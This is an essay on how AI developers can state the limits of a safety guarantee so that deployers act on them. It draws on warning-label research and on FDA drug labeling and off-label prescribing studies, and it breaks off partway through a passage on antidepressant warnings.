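# Stating the limits of an AI safety guarantee so that deployers heed them

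## What a safety guarantee covers and how a stated limit could change behaviour

A safety guarantee is any statement by a developer or an outside evaluator that an AI system is safe enough to use. It can range from a single test result to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given deployment. The developer is the organisation that builds and documents the AI model or product. The deployer is the organisation or person who puts the system into use and chooses its settings, permissions and tasks. Developers can test a system only for some uses and conditions, and deployers often want it for others. So developers write down limits and hope that deployers will read them and choose differently.

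Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own, for tidying a company's shared files. The developer's claim is that the agent does not delete files it should keep. The evidence is a record of 1,000 test tasks without a wrong deletion. All the tasks involved office documents, instructions in English and version 2 of the agent. These make up the scope, meaning the uses, users, settings and versions for which the developer has evidence. The tests also had a condition, which was that a person approved each deletion before it went ahead.

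Someone who knows only the claim will probably assume the agent is safe with files in general. A non-claim blocks that reading by stating explicitly something the guarantee does not assert, such as "we have not tested this agent on databases". A careful reader could work out the same thing from a description of the tests, but few customers will study that description before they switch the product on.

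The literature on safety cases makes a similar division. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) name four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope covers the conditions as well as the changes to the system that the argument allows for, how long it holds, and the uses it excludes, such as medical diagnosis. In their sketch of a safety case for a large general-purpose model, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and must write a new case once that allowance runs out, so the guarantee can lapse even if the product itself hasn't changed.

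Buhl and colleagues also note that people put general-purpose systems to open-ended use, and nobody can assess every way in which that might go wrong. The list of possible non-claims therefore has no natural end, so the developer has to pick the ones that matter. This difficulty mostly doesn't apply to the file-tidying agent.

### Four kinds of limit

Limits differ in what the developer knows, and a deployer should respond to them differently.

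| Kind of limit | In the invented case | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Nobody ran the agent on databases | Test it there first, or keep it away from them |
| Tested and found weak | With instructions in Portuguese, it deleted a wrong file in 40 of 1,000 tasks | Give instructions in English |
| True only under a condition | The clean result depends on a person approving each deletion | Leave the approval step switched on |
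| Not knowable by the method used | 1,000 tasks will probably miss a fault that strikes once in 10,000 | Keep backups and watch the agent at work |

Vague wording can easily hide the difference between the top two rows. "We have not verified performance in Portuguese" could mean that nobody tested it or that a test found a 4% error rate. A developer who knows about the 4% error rate but writes "not verified" leaves out the fact the deployer most needs.

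For the bottom row, suppose the agent deletes a wrong file once in every 10,000 tasks, at random. The chance that it completes 1,000 tasks without an error is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90%, so the developer should expect a clean test. But 1,000 clean tasks show only, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a company that runs 50,000 tasks a month could lose 150 files a month, which would still be consistent with the test result.

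A larger test would shrink that number. It would not help where the test measures a stand-in for the real harm, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on AI safety evaluations. To judge whether a model makes a biological attack easier, for example, evaluators check whether it gives relevant information or shortens the planning in a made-up scenario.

### From a written limit to a changed decision

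Many psychologists who study product warnings use the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed with colleagues. It divides the path from message to behaviour into stages, and a block at any stage can stop the message. In the version described in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who must pay attention to it, understand it, reconcile it with existing beliefs and feel motivated to comply before any behaviour changes. A later version, summarised in *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010), separates noticing a warning from paying attention to it long enough to take it in. It also includes the effects of the surroundings, such as poor lighting or other people.

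With the file-tidying agent, the engineer might never see the limit on human approval, because it is deep in a long document that went to the purchasing department and not to her. If she does get the document, she may skim past the line. If she reads it, she may not connect "human confirmation" with the setting she is about to turn off because it slows everything down, or she may dismiss the line as something the developer's lawyers added. Even if she understands and believes it, she may have a deadline, or a manager who controls the setting and wants it off.

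The last of these obstacles matters more for AI than for most of the products in the warning research. Someone who reads the warning on a bottle of drain cleaner can open a window, but in an organisation the person who reads about a limit often lacks the power to act on it. Wogalter and colleagues do describe a chain in which safety information passes from manufacturer to distributor to employer to end user, with feedback passing back up, and the message can be lost at each handover.

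The losses multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a limits document goes out to 1,000 deployers. Half of them open it, which leaves 500. Of those, 60% notice the limit (300), 70% of the ones who notice it understand it (210), and 50% of the ones who understand it act on it (105). In one line:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105

About 10% of deployers change what they do, although no step loses more than half of the people who reach it. The result is far below the 50% who get through each of the weakest steps, so the usual image of a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link is too optimistic. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* applies that image to public campaigns. Perfectly clear wording would raise understanding to 100% and the final figure to 150 deployers. Getting everyone to open the document would raise the final figure to 210, provided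 that the reluctant openers then read as carefully as the willing ones, which is doubtful.

Real figures of this sort exist for a different kind of warning, the kind a web browser shows on a fake site. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, had 60 people buy small items online and then sent them fake shop emails that linked to fake login pages. Ten participants used a browser that showed a small pop-up without stopping them. Eight of the ten saw it at least once, three read it in full, three understood what it meant, and one heeded it. Another 20 used a browser that covered the fake page and made them choose between leaving and going on. All 20 left, though only 13 had read the whole warning.

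People can skip steps and still stay safe if the warning interrupts them and the easy way out is the safe one. Two participants who saw a similar blocking screen in another browser never read it. They thought the site was broken, closed the window four or five times, and came to no harm. But interruption alone was not enough. The screen resembled a routine alert that its users had seen many times, and nine of the 20 people in its group gave their details to a fake site. The more often people see a warning, the less they notice it, which psychologists call habituation. This is a reason for developers to be sparing with non-claims, since every trivial one makes the next easier to ignore.

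Warnings can change behaviour, although Pepper's review of the research in *Warning Signs* (1989) concluded that there was no evidence of any effect. He cited an experiment in which signs did change how office workers used a telephone, a copier and a door, at least until complying became inconvenient. Stronger evidence has come since then. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis, pools 243 results from 66 papers and reports each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For labels that urge people to cut down or stop, the correlation falls from 0.32 for attention to 0.18 for behaviour, roughly as expected if some people are lost at each step between noticing a warning and acting on it. For labels about using a product safely, it is 0.35 for attention and 0.39 for behaviour. The effect therefore commonly shrinks between attention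 and behaviour, but not always, and instructions on how to use a product seem to change behaviour more than appeals to use it less.

Placement and wording account for part of the loss, and developers control both. The University Record's *Product warning labels* describes experiments in which people were secretly filmed using drain cleaner and wood sealant. Moving information from the safety section of the label into the directions for use raised the share who read it from 48% to 82%. Replacing "use in a well-ventilated area" with "open a window" more than doubled the number who complied. The master's thesis *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness* reports a similar experiment in which a superfluous sentence before the critical one significantly reduced compliance, because people stopped reading before they reached it. Only 37% of users complied with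 the most effective label in that experiment.

### Remove the hazard, then guard, then warn

Figures like that 37% are why safety engineers treat warnings as a last resort. Laughery and Wogalter, in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, give the order of preference for consumer products: design the hazard out, put a guard between the hazard and the user if that is not feasible, and only then warn. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US government's version for workplaces, has five levels, from eliminating a hazard down to protective equipment. The upper levels are preferred because they work "without significant human interaction"; a guard, for example, works without anyone having to read it.

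For the file-tidying agent, designing the hazard out could mean that the agent cannot delete files and only moves them to a folder from which staff can restore them. A guard could be an approval step that the deployer cannot switch off. Both are enforced limits, which are restrictions built into the product, its defaults or its access rules that hold whether or not anyone knows about them. Stating the limit in the documentation is the last step. The European Commission's *Article 9* text of the AI Act sets the same order for high-risk AI systems: design the risk out as far as technically feasible, control what remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

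Manufacturers do not always follow the order, and sometimes they have reasons. Laughery and Wogalter discuss car seats that recline almost flat. In a moving car this is dangerous, because the shoulder belt no longer touches the passenger's chest. Most people do not know that, and nearly all manufacturers deal with it by a warning in the owner's manual. They could build a seat that does not go so far back, or a switch that stops the car from driving while the seat is down. They kept the full recline because they believed customers wanted it, and because a tired driver can pull over and sleep. (The switch would allow that as well, which makes the second reason a weak one.)

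AI developers face a harder version of the same trade-off, since the dangerous ability is often the useful one. An agent that can do nothing irreversible can't do some of the work people bought it for. The hierarchy also starts from a hazard that somebody has identified, but nobody knows whether the file-tidying agent is dangerous when used on databases. The developer can block it from databases anyway, which takes that use away from every customer for whom it would have worked well, or can say plainly that the use is untested and leave the choice to the deployer. Leaving the choice to the deployer relies on all the steps in the previous section. Developers can also combine blocking with warning, as Laughery and Wogalter would by putting a fence around a power station and hanging a warning sign on it.

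### Heeding a limit without giving up the product

A warning can also lead people to avoid more than they need to. If an agent is described as untested on databases, a customer who keeps it away from databases has heeded the limit, but one who cancels the contract when the company only wanted its office documents tidied has over-avoided. A doctor makes a similar mistake by no longer prescribing a drug to anyone because its label warns of a danger to one group of patients. Giving up the product is not always a mistake, though. Laughery and Wogalter count the choice of whether to use a product at all among the things a warning should inform, and a company that needs an agent only for databases would be right not to use this one.

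A good statement of limits stops uses outside the guarantee's scope without deterring uses within it, but a statement that does better at one can do worse at the other. Suppose that, of 100 deployers, 80 plan a use within the scope and 20 plan one outside it. An alarming statement stops 18 of the 20 out-of-scope uses but also deters 40 of the 80 in-scope ones, while a precise statement stops 15 and deters only 2. The alarming statement prevents three more out-of-scope uses but loses 38 more in-scope ones, so it is better only if one out-of-scope use does more harm than about 13 in-scope uses do good. That is hard to believe for an agent that might mislay a few documents, but could easily be true for one that might wipe a hospital's records.

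Researchers measuring the effect of a limits statement therefore have to count both the deployers who heed it and those who over-avoid, giving up uses that the guarantee covers. Both responses reduce use, so researchers cannot distinguish them if they record only a drop in use after a warning.

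## The US prescription drug label and off-label prescribing

Each US prescription drug has a label, a document of many pages for health professionals. In the label, the drug's maker states the limits of the drug by describing its dangers and the uses that the evidence supports. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approves the text. Doctors may legally prescribe the drug for other uses, which is called off-label prescribing. Researchers have measured how common this is and how the patients fare.

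### How the label grades a limit

The label's current layout comes from FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), which the agency first proposed in December 2000. A summary called Highlights comes first, then a table of contents, then numbered sections in rough order of clinical importance. According to FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources*, every new prescription drug approved since June 2001 must follow this layout, though the makers of many older drugs can keep the old one.

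The label's statements about use fall into five grades. Most of the tests in the table come from title 21, section 201.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). The test for a limitation of use comes from FDA's *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2018), a draft guidance for drug makers.

| Grade | Test for including it | Place in the full label |
|---|---|---|
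| Indication (an approved use) | Substantial evidence that the drug works for this use, normally from adequate and well-controlled studies | Section 1 |
| Limitation of use | Reasonable concern or uncertainty about the balance of risk and benefit in some group or situation | Section 1, under its own heading |
| Contraindication | The risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | Section 4 |
| Warning or precaution | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard | Section 5 |
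| Boxed warning | A contraindication or serious warning, especially about death or serious injury, that the FDA wants in a box | Before section 1, with a summary of up to 20 lines in Highlights |

Makers need stronger evidence to claim a benefit than to warn of a harm. They must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, even if nobody has proved it. The rule for contraindications, which go in section 4 of the label, is stricter. The maker may list only known hazards, so an allergy to the drug does not belong there if nobody has had a severe allergic reaction to it. If there are no known contraindications, the section must read "None", so that doctors can tell it wasn't left blank by mistake.

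Some conditions belong in the indication itself. The FDA gives the example of a lung cancer drug for patients whose tumours have tested positive for a particular genetic change. The equivalent for the file-tidying agent would be to describe it as "for deleting files with a person's approval" instead of listing the approval step among the caveats.

A label states a limitation of use when the evidence suggests that a use is a bad idea but does not justify ruling it out. One of the FDA's model texts is for a blood pressure drug that can harm kidney development in babies under one year old. Another is for a migraine treatment, because several trials have failed to show that it prevents migraines. A third is for a cholesterol-lowering drug whose effect on heart disease and death "has not been determined". The trials of that drug measured cholesterol as a stand-in for heart attacks, and CSET points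 out the same weakness in tests of AI models.

A lack of data alone is generally not enough reason to add a statement under this heading. If the FDA has approved a drug to prevent the rejection of transplanted hearts, it does not want the label to mention the lack of data on lung transplants unless there is some reason for concern. In a 2017 presentation for drug makers, *Considerations for Developing the INDICATIONS AND USAGE Section of Prescription Drug Labeling*, Herndon, a doctor on the agency's labeling team, warned that the heading is "not a wastebasket for all possible disclaimers".

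The FDA makes exceptions for mistakes that doctors are likely to make. If many people believe a drug works for a condition but the evidence points the other way, it can require the label to say that evidence is lacking. It can also require a warning about an unapproved use that is both common and dangerous. AI developers could choose among the endless possible non-claims in the same way, by stating those where there is a known reason to worry or where people are already making mistakes.

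An indication can also be wider than the trials behind it. Herndon's slides include a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Its six-month trial took only Japanese patients who lived independently, breathed normally and had had the disease for two years or less, but the indication has none of these restrictions. The FDA allows this when its reviewers judge that the results carry over to other patients, though generally not from adults to children. It wants the details of the trials in section 14 rather than section 1, because doctors might mistake them for limits and, for example, stop a drug for a chronic illness after 12 weeks because the trials lasted 12 weeks. This would be the over-avoidance described in the previous section. However, a doctor who reads only section 1 does not learn the scope of the evidence.

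The 2018 guidance is not binding, and the FDA's *Labeling and Promotion Guidances* still listed it as a draft in the spring of 2026.

### A lung cancer drug with a limitation of use

Herndon replaced the names of real drugs with "DRUG-X", but the details of one example match necitumumab, an antibody sold as Portrazza. Section 1 of the label lists its indication as the first treatment, together with two chemotherapy drugs, for squamous non-small cell lung cancer that has spread. (Squamous describes the type of cell in which the cancer starts.) The next lines, under "Limitations of Use", advise against giving the drug to patients with the non-squamous type, because in a clinical trial it made them sicker and did not help. Cross-references lead to sections 5.6 and 14.2.

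Section 5.6 gives the results of the trial, which compared chemotherapy plus the new drug with chemotherapy alone. Serious toxic effects occurred in 51% of patients on the new drug and 41% of those on chemotherapy alone. Toxic effects were fatal in 16% and 10% respectively, or about one more fatal case for every 17 patients given the drug. Cardiac arrest or sudden death within 30 days of the last dose was also more common with the drug, at 3.3% against 1.3%. According to Section 14.2, the investigators closed the trial early, after 633 patients had enrolled, because of the extra deaths and blood clots.

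A doctor in a hurry gets the advice and the reason for it in two sentences, right next to the approved use, and a doctor who doubts the advice can look up the data. This is a good model for a limit of the "tested and found weak" kind. It also shows how hard the grades are to keep apart, since a drug that did not help these patients and killed some of them might seem to meet the test for a contraindication. Herndon explains that contraindications mean "never use" and usually rest on small datasets, because a fatal reaction rules out further study, while limitations of use often come from planned trials. But she concedes that the data lie on a spectrum while the recommendations fall into separate categories, so reviewers have to draw a line somewhere.

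Another of her examples is a drug for Castleman's disease, a rare disorder of the lymph nodes. Its limitation of use concerns patients who also have HIV or a certain herpes virus. The limitation gives three facts in one sentence: the maker did not study the drug in these patients, the drug is not recommended for them, and in the laboratory it did not bind to the herpes virus's version of the protein it is meant to block. With only the first fact, a doctor would have to guess whether the lack of testing mattered.

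### Whom the label binds

The label restricts the maker much more than the doctor. Federal law forbids a company to sell a drug for a use the FDA has not approved, even if the agency has approved it for another. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains that officials can determine the use a company intends from its advertising, its sales claims and any other relevant source. A company that promotes a sleeping pill for anxiety is therefore selling an unapproved product, although the pill is the same. The company does not commit an offence merely by knowing that doctors prescribe the pill for anxiety, a point the FDA wrote into its rules in 2021.

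Doctors may prescribe an approved drug "to *any* patient for *any* use", according to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*. The US Supreme Court has called off-label prescribing an "accepted and necessary corollary" of having an agency that regulates drugs but not the practice of medicine. Outside constraints include the law on controlled substances, state licensing rules and insurers, which may refuse to pay.

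The company often knows more than anyone about an unapproved use, and doctors considering that use want the information, but the company also profits if they go ahead. The FDA's 2025 guidance is meant to let companies share the information without promoting the use. They may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbook material and their own presentations of such sources, provided that the studies are scientifically sound and later research has not refuted them. If a company follows the guidance, the FDA will not treat the communication, on its own, as evidence that the company intends the new use.

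The guidance also recommends disclosures that amount to a template for stating what a developer does not claim. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use and that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness. It should give the approved uses with their limitations, the contraindications, and any serious risks relevant to the unapproved use. It should describe the weaknesses of the studies, cite sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion, and name any study authors it paid. It should keep this material separate from advertising for the approved uses, in a different part of the conference booth, a different email, or a different web page with no direct link between the two. The FDA's reason is that doctors who see both together may conclude that the agency has approved all the uses. AI developers who publish a product's limits and its sales claims on the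 same page could have the same problem. The guidance is only advice, and the FDA issued it in January 2025 as not yet for implementation because the White House budget office was still reviewing several parts, including the disclosures.

To compare levels of detail in such disclosures, Chansky, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, interviewed 35 cancer specialists and 35 primary care doctors for the FDA. Each doctor read a short report in favour of using imiquimod, a skin cream, on an early form of skin cancer, with three versions of a disclosure in random order. All three versions stated that the use was unapproved. The vaguest added that other results "may not support" the conclusion. The middle version cited a study with contrary results. The most specific reported that, in that study, the cancer returned in 9.6% of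 patients within three years and 10% of the patients dropped out because of bad reactions.

After the specific version, more than three-quarters of the doctors said they would not prescribe the cream for this use or were less likely to, compared with slightly under half after the vague one. One doctor said the vague wording "makes me sleep best at night", because it let the doctor use the drug without knowing what was wrong. The result is suggestive at best, because the doctors were volunteers from research panels, were discussing a drug outside their field, had already talked about the hazards of off-label use, and reported only what they would do. Still, about two-thirds of the off-label prescribers in the group had never seen unfavourable data on an off-label use, so the usual alternative to a specific disclosure may be no disclosure at all.

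Courts give makers another reason to write for doctors. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug has a duty to warn the prescribing doctor rather than the patient directly. The name comes from a 1966 federal appeals court decision, Sterling Drug v. Cornish. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks against the benefits and decides what to pass on. A maker that has warned the doctor adequately has generally met its duty, even if the doctor never mentions the risk to the patient. Exceptions include a 1999 decision by New Jersey's supreme court that makers could not simply rely on the doctrine when they advertise a drug directly to patients.

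Under the doctrine, a patient who sues over a poor warning usually also has to show that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision. The case can fail if the doctor already knew of the risk or would have prescribed the drug anyway. A jury has to decide whether a better warning would have changed one doctor's decision, and an experiment with limits statements would test the same effect on many deployers.

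### How often doctors prescribe off-label

The standard figure, that about a fifth of US prescribing is off-label, comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which used a nationally representative survey of office doctors from 2001. The study covered 160 drugs, made up of the 100 most used and 60 picked at random from other common ones (Dartmouth Medical School, 2006). For each pairing of a drug with a diagnosis, the researchers checked whether the FDA had approved the use and, if not, whether strong scientific evidence supported it.

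Off-label uses made up 21% of the total, or about 150 million. Of these, 73% had little or no scientific support (95% confidence interval 61% to 84%), so about 15% of all use was both off-label and poorly supported. The off-label share varied widely between drugs. It was 46% for heart drugs (excluding blood pressure and cholesterol drugs) and 83% for gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain. According to a summary by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), strong evidence supported only 4% of the off-label use of psychiatric drugs, and diabetes drugs were the only class in which supported off-label uses outnumbered poorly supported ones.

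Some doctors do not know when they are prescribing off-label. In a national survey published in *Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety*, US physicians correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time. In terms of the C-HIP model from the previous section, the label's message often fails well before the motivation stage.

Newer figures vary a great deal with the method. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, linked 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 to medical conditions that 46,770 patients had reported in a household survey. About 44% of the prescriptions were off-label if the condition linked to the prescription had to match an approved use, and 25% if any of the patient's conditions could match. The true figure probably lies between the two, because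 the strict test can count a prescription as off-label due to a coding error, while the loose test counts an antidepressant prescribed for sleep as on-label if the patient also has depression.

Blankart and Lichtenberg also report that 54% of prescriptions were contraindicated. That figure is not believable if "contraindicated" has its legal meaning, which is that the drug clearly does more harm than good. They counted a prescription as contraindicated if any of the patient's recorded conditions appeared on a database's list for that drug, and they matched conditions by three-character diagnosis codes, which group related illnesses together. A British study that they cite used computerised medication records and found contraindicated use in only 4.3 per 1,000 patients on several drugs in a year. The 54% is mainly useful as a caution to anyone who wants to count violations of a limit automatically,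 because the count depends heavily on how loosely the limit is read.

Prescribing can move far from the label, as it has with trazodone, which the FDA approved in 1981 only for depression. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label and most of those for insomnia. Doctors prescribed it for insomnia more often than any other drug, including zolpidem, an approved sleeping pill. Experts disagree about whether it works for insomnia. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, while two systematic reviews concluded that it is effective.

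### Whether patients come to harm

The best evidence on harm comes from a Quebec study, *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016), which followed 46,021 adults who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Doctors could record the reason for each prescription and the outcome of the treatment in their clinics' electronic record system, so the researchers did not have to guess the reason from a list of diagnoses. About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and HMP Global Learning Network reports that about 81% of those lacked strong evidence.

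| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 patient-months | Rate relative to on-label use, after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | (not given in the abstract) | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |

The difference between 19.7 and 12.5 is modest in absolute terms, at about one extra adverse event for every 116 years of off-label treatment. When good evidence supported an off-label use, results were close to those of on-label use, and the excess harm was concentrated where the evidence was weak. This suggests that whether a use is on the label is a poor guide to its danger, and that the strength of the evidence is a better one.

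"No extra harm" is only the best guess, because the group with strong evidence was small, at roughly 3,400 prescriptions, and its interval runs from a 12% lower rate to a 38% higher one. The study was also observational. Dreischulte, quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, points out that patients on off-label drugs are likely to be more vulnerable in the first place, which may be why drug companies kept them out of the original trials. If patients on poorly supported treatments were also the ones who had run out of other options, part of the difference between the two off-label groups would come from the patients and not from the treatments. This problem is worse for Blankart and Lichtenberg's finding that off-label use is associated with worse health, because they measured both at the same time and sick people are more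 likely to need unusual treatments.

### For and against leaving the choice to doctors

The case for off-label use is strongest where the alternative is no treatment. Drug companies have historically kept children and pregnant women out of trials for fear of harming them, so a doctor who stuck to the label would often have nothing to offer them. *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 45 studies, found that 56% of prescriptions for children in hospital were off-label or for unlicensed drugs. People with rare diseases and patients for whom every approved drug has failed are in a similar position. Chansky and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors use half to three-quarters of cancer therapies off-label.

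Labels also lag behind what doctors know. Manufacturers have to correct a label that has become inaccurate, but nobody can make them apply for a new use, and once a drug is generic they have little reason to. Kadiyala and colleagues use trazodone as an example. A trial of the kind the FDA requires costs about $19 million, and Americans spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019 alone. Society would gain from knowing whether it works. But a manufacturer that paid for the trial would lose most of its sales if the drug turned out not to work, and would share the gains with every other manufacturer if it did. A label can therefore omit a drug's main use for decades even though nobody has decided that the use is bad.

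The case against off-label prescribing rests on treatments that seemed reasonable until someone tested them. Doctors prescribed hormone replacement therapy to prevent heart disease, based on observational studies, until a randomised trial showed that it raised the rates of heart disease and breast cancer. They gave low-dose aspirin to healthy older people for similar reasons, and a trial found more major bleeding and no net benefit. The FDA's 2025 guidance describes a worse case. Many patients have minor irregularities of heartbeat after a heart attack, and experts widely believed that drugs to suppress these would save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregularities, but in a controlled trial the patients who took them died at two and a half times the rate of those who did not.

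Patients can also be harmed by missing a treatment that works, which no adverse-event study will detect. The FDA also argues that companies would have less reason to run trials if they could freely sell drugs for untested uses. This argument supports restricting manufacturers, but it doesn't settle how much freedom doctors should have. On this evidence, the US policy of restricting promotion tightly while leaving prescribing loosely regulated seems defensible, but it does little to help doctors tell well-supported off-label uses from bad ones. The label generally has no information about either. Researchers have studied in some detail whether adding a warning to the label changes what doctors prescribe.

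### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug has a short list of uses. Omeprazole, a stomach-acid drug and the most common drug in Blankart and Lichtenberg's sample, has nine indications and 17 contraindications in the database they used. Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose AI model. If the developer listed every use as an indication, no use would be off-label, and if it listed only the uses its tests covered, nearly every use would be off-label. Such a list fits better where a developer builds a product for one job or where the law requires a stated purpose, as the FDA does for AI sold as a medical device.

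Drugs also stay the same. Trazodone is the same molecule that the FDA approved in 1981, so a study from the 1990s still applies to it. AI developers replace or update their models within months, and a change in the model, its tools or its default settings can make earlier tests irrelevant. The Quebec study covered five years of prescriptions and took several more years to analyze. An AI study that took as long would describe a product that no longer existed. An AI limits statement therefore needs a version number and an expiry date.

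The most serious difference is that no regulator approves the text published with a general-purpose model. If a drug label doesn't mention lung transplants, a doctor can infer something from the omission, because FDA reviewers have looked at the data and would have asked for a line about them if they had seen cause for concern. A customer whose AI developer doesn't mention databases cannot tell whether the tests went well, went badly or never took place. The FDA's practice of leaving out most untested uses would therefore be a bad one for AI developers to copy without such a review. AI developers also face no equivalent of the rule on promotion. Consumer law forbids deceptive claims, but a developer can generally advertise a model for a task without first proving that it is safe for that task.

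Doctors are not especially careful with drug labels, and deployers of AI agents will probably be even less careful, in general, with a limits statement. A doctor has years of training, can lose their licence, and considers one patient at a time. A deployer may have no such training or licence at stake, and a single choice of settings can affect every task the agent carries out.

An AI developer has an advantage over a drug maker because it can often enforce a limit on use instead of relying on words. The maker of trazodone cannot produce a tablet that works for depression but not for insomnia, so drug regulators have to rely heavily on wording and on restricting who may prescribe.

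## What happened to prescribing when drug warnings were added

Drug makers write their labels for doctors, who are trained to understand a warning and can act on it. If written limits work on anyone, they should work on doctors. The FDA has added warnings to many drugs already on the market, and researchers can track the effects through insurance claims, which record nearly every filled prescription. The effects range from a drop in use of more than a third to no change.

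### Forty-nine studies of FDA warnings

Dusetzina (2011), in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, presented a systematic review that was published in *Medical Care* in 2012. She and her colleagues screened 1,432 articles from 1990 to 2010 and kept 49, which covered 16 drugs or drug classes. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants. About half looked at boxed warnings, and many of the rest looked at public advisories or letters to doctors. The reviewers sorted the messages by what the FDA wanted doctors to do.

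| What the FDA advised | What doctors did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious with the drug in general | Anything from a large fall in use to almost nothing | Patients moved from rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, to other diabetes drugs after an alert about heart risks |
| Avoid the drug in one group of patients | Prescribed less to that group, and also somewhat less to others | Antipsychotics for elderly people with dementia |
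| Do not combine it with certain other drugs | Cut back slowly, often only after a year or more and repeated warnings | Cisapride, a heartburn drug |
| Monitor patients who take it | Little or no lasting increase in monitoring | Blood sugar tests for patients on antipsychotics |

The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because the studies used such different methods (O'Reilly, 2012, *FDA drug warnings often ineffective, study says*). The ranking in the table is also rough, because most rows are based on only a few drugs.

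The last row matters most for AI. Advice to monitor patients generally reduced use of the drug, but monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Apparently many doctors found it easier to stop prescribing a drug than to keep ordering blood tests. UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), a press release on the review, describes a similar case. The FDA warned against taking long-acting beta agonists, a class of asthma drug, without a second drug to control the disease. Few patients were taking both before the warning, and the share did not rise significantly afterwards.

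Both messages stated a condition, like the human approval step that the file-tidying agent's guarantee depends on. If deployers behave as these doctors did, some will stop using the agent when they read about the condition, and most of the rest will not change their settings.

Part of the explanation is that patients and physicians were largely unaware of the specific recommendations, which Dusetzina lists among the common findings. Most of the 49 studies could not test this because they used insurance claims, which record what a doctor prescribed but not what the doctor had read.

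### Cisapride and the doctors who kept combining it

Cisapride could cause a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs that slowed its breakdown or also affected the heart's rhythm. The FDA issued its first warning in February 1995. In June 1998 it declared cisapride contraindicated for all such patients and informed doctors of the change.

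Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared prescribing at three sites in the year before and the year after the 1998 action, which put the strictest grade of limit on the drug's US label because of a risk of sudden death. The share of cisapride users with a contraindication fell by two percentage points at each site, from 26% to 24%, from 30% to 28%, and from 60% to 58%.

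The Dusetzina review reports a better outcome for the same drug, with large reductions in dangerous combinations after the third alert, in June 1998. Both accounts could be right. Smalley and colleagues counted patients whose illness made cisapride dangerous as well as those on a dangerous combination, and a doctor may find it easier to change a second prescription than to take a patient with heart disease off a drug that helps. They also measured the share of cisapride users who were in danger. If doctors prescribed less cisapride to everyone, the number of patients in danger would have fallen while the share stayed the same.

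A second study found a much lower rate of contraindicated prescribing. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, researchers examined 131,485 cisapride prescriptions filled after the warnings began to appear on the label and found that 3.4% overlapped with a contraindicated drug. This figure had to be lower than the one from Smalley and colleagues because the study counted prescriptions and looked only at drug combinations. Its most useful finding is that the same doctor had prescribed both drugs in half of the dangerous pairs.

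The other half probably includes many doctors who did not know what a colleague had prescribed. Better wording would not have helped them, but a computer check at the pharmacy could have, and Dutch pharmacies already ran such checks on each new prescription. AI deployments have the same weakness when one team reads the limits document and another controls the settings. But the doctors who wrote both prescriptions had all the facts about the patient, and did not know the limit, forgot it or overrode it.

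### Antidepressants for young people

In 2003 and 2004 the FDA issued several advisories that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, and in October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning. The evidence came from placebo-controlled trials, in which the risk was between 1.7 and 2 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, depending on the calculation. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely and had not advised them to stop treating depression.

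Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, measured the response in 11 US health plans with about 7.5 million members aged 10 to 64. They used an interrupted time series, the standard method for judging the effect of a policy that starts everywhere at once. Researchers fit a line to the data from before the policy, extend it forward and compare it with what happened. In its simplest form the model is:

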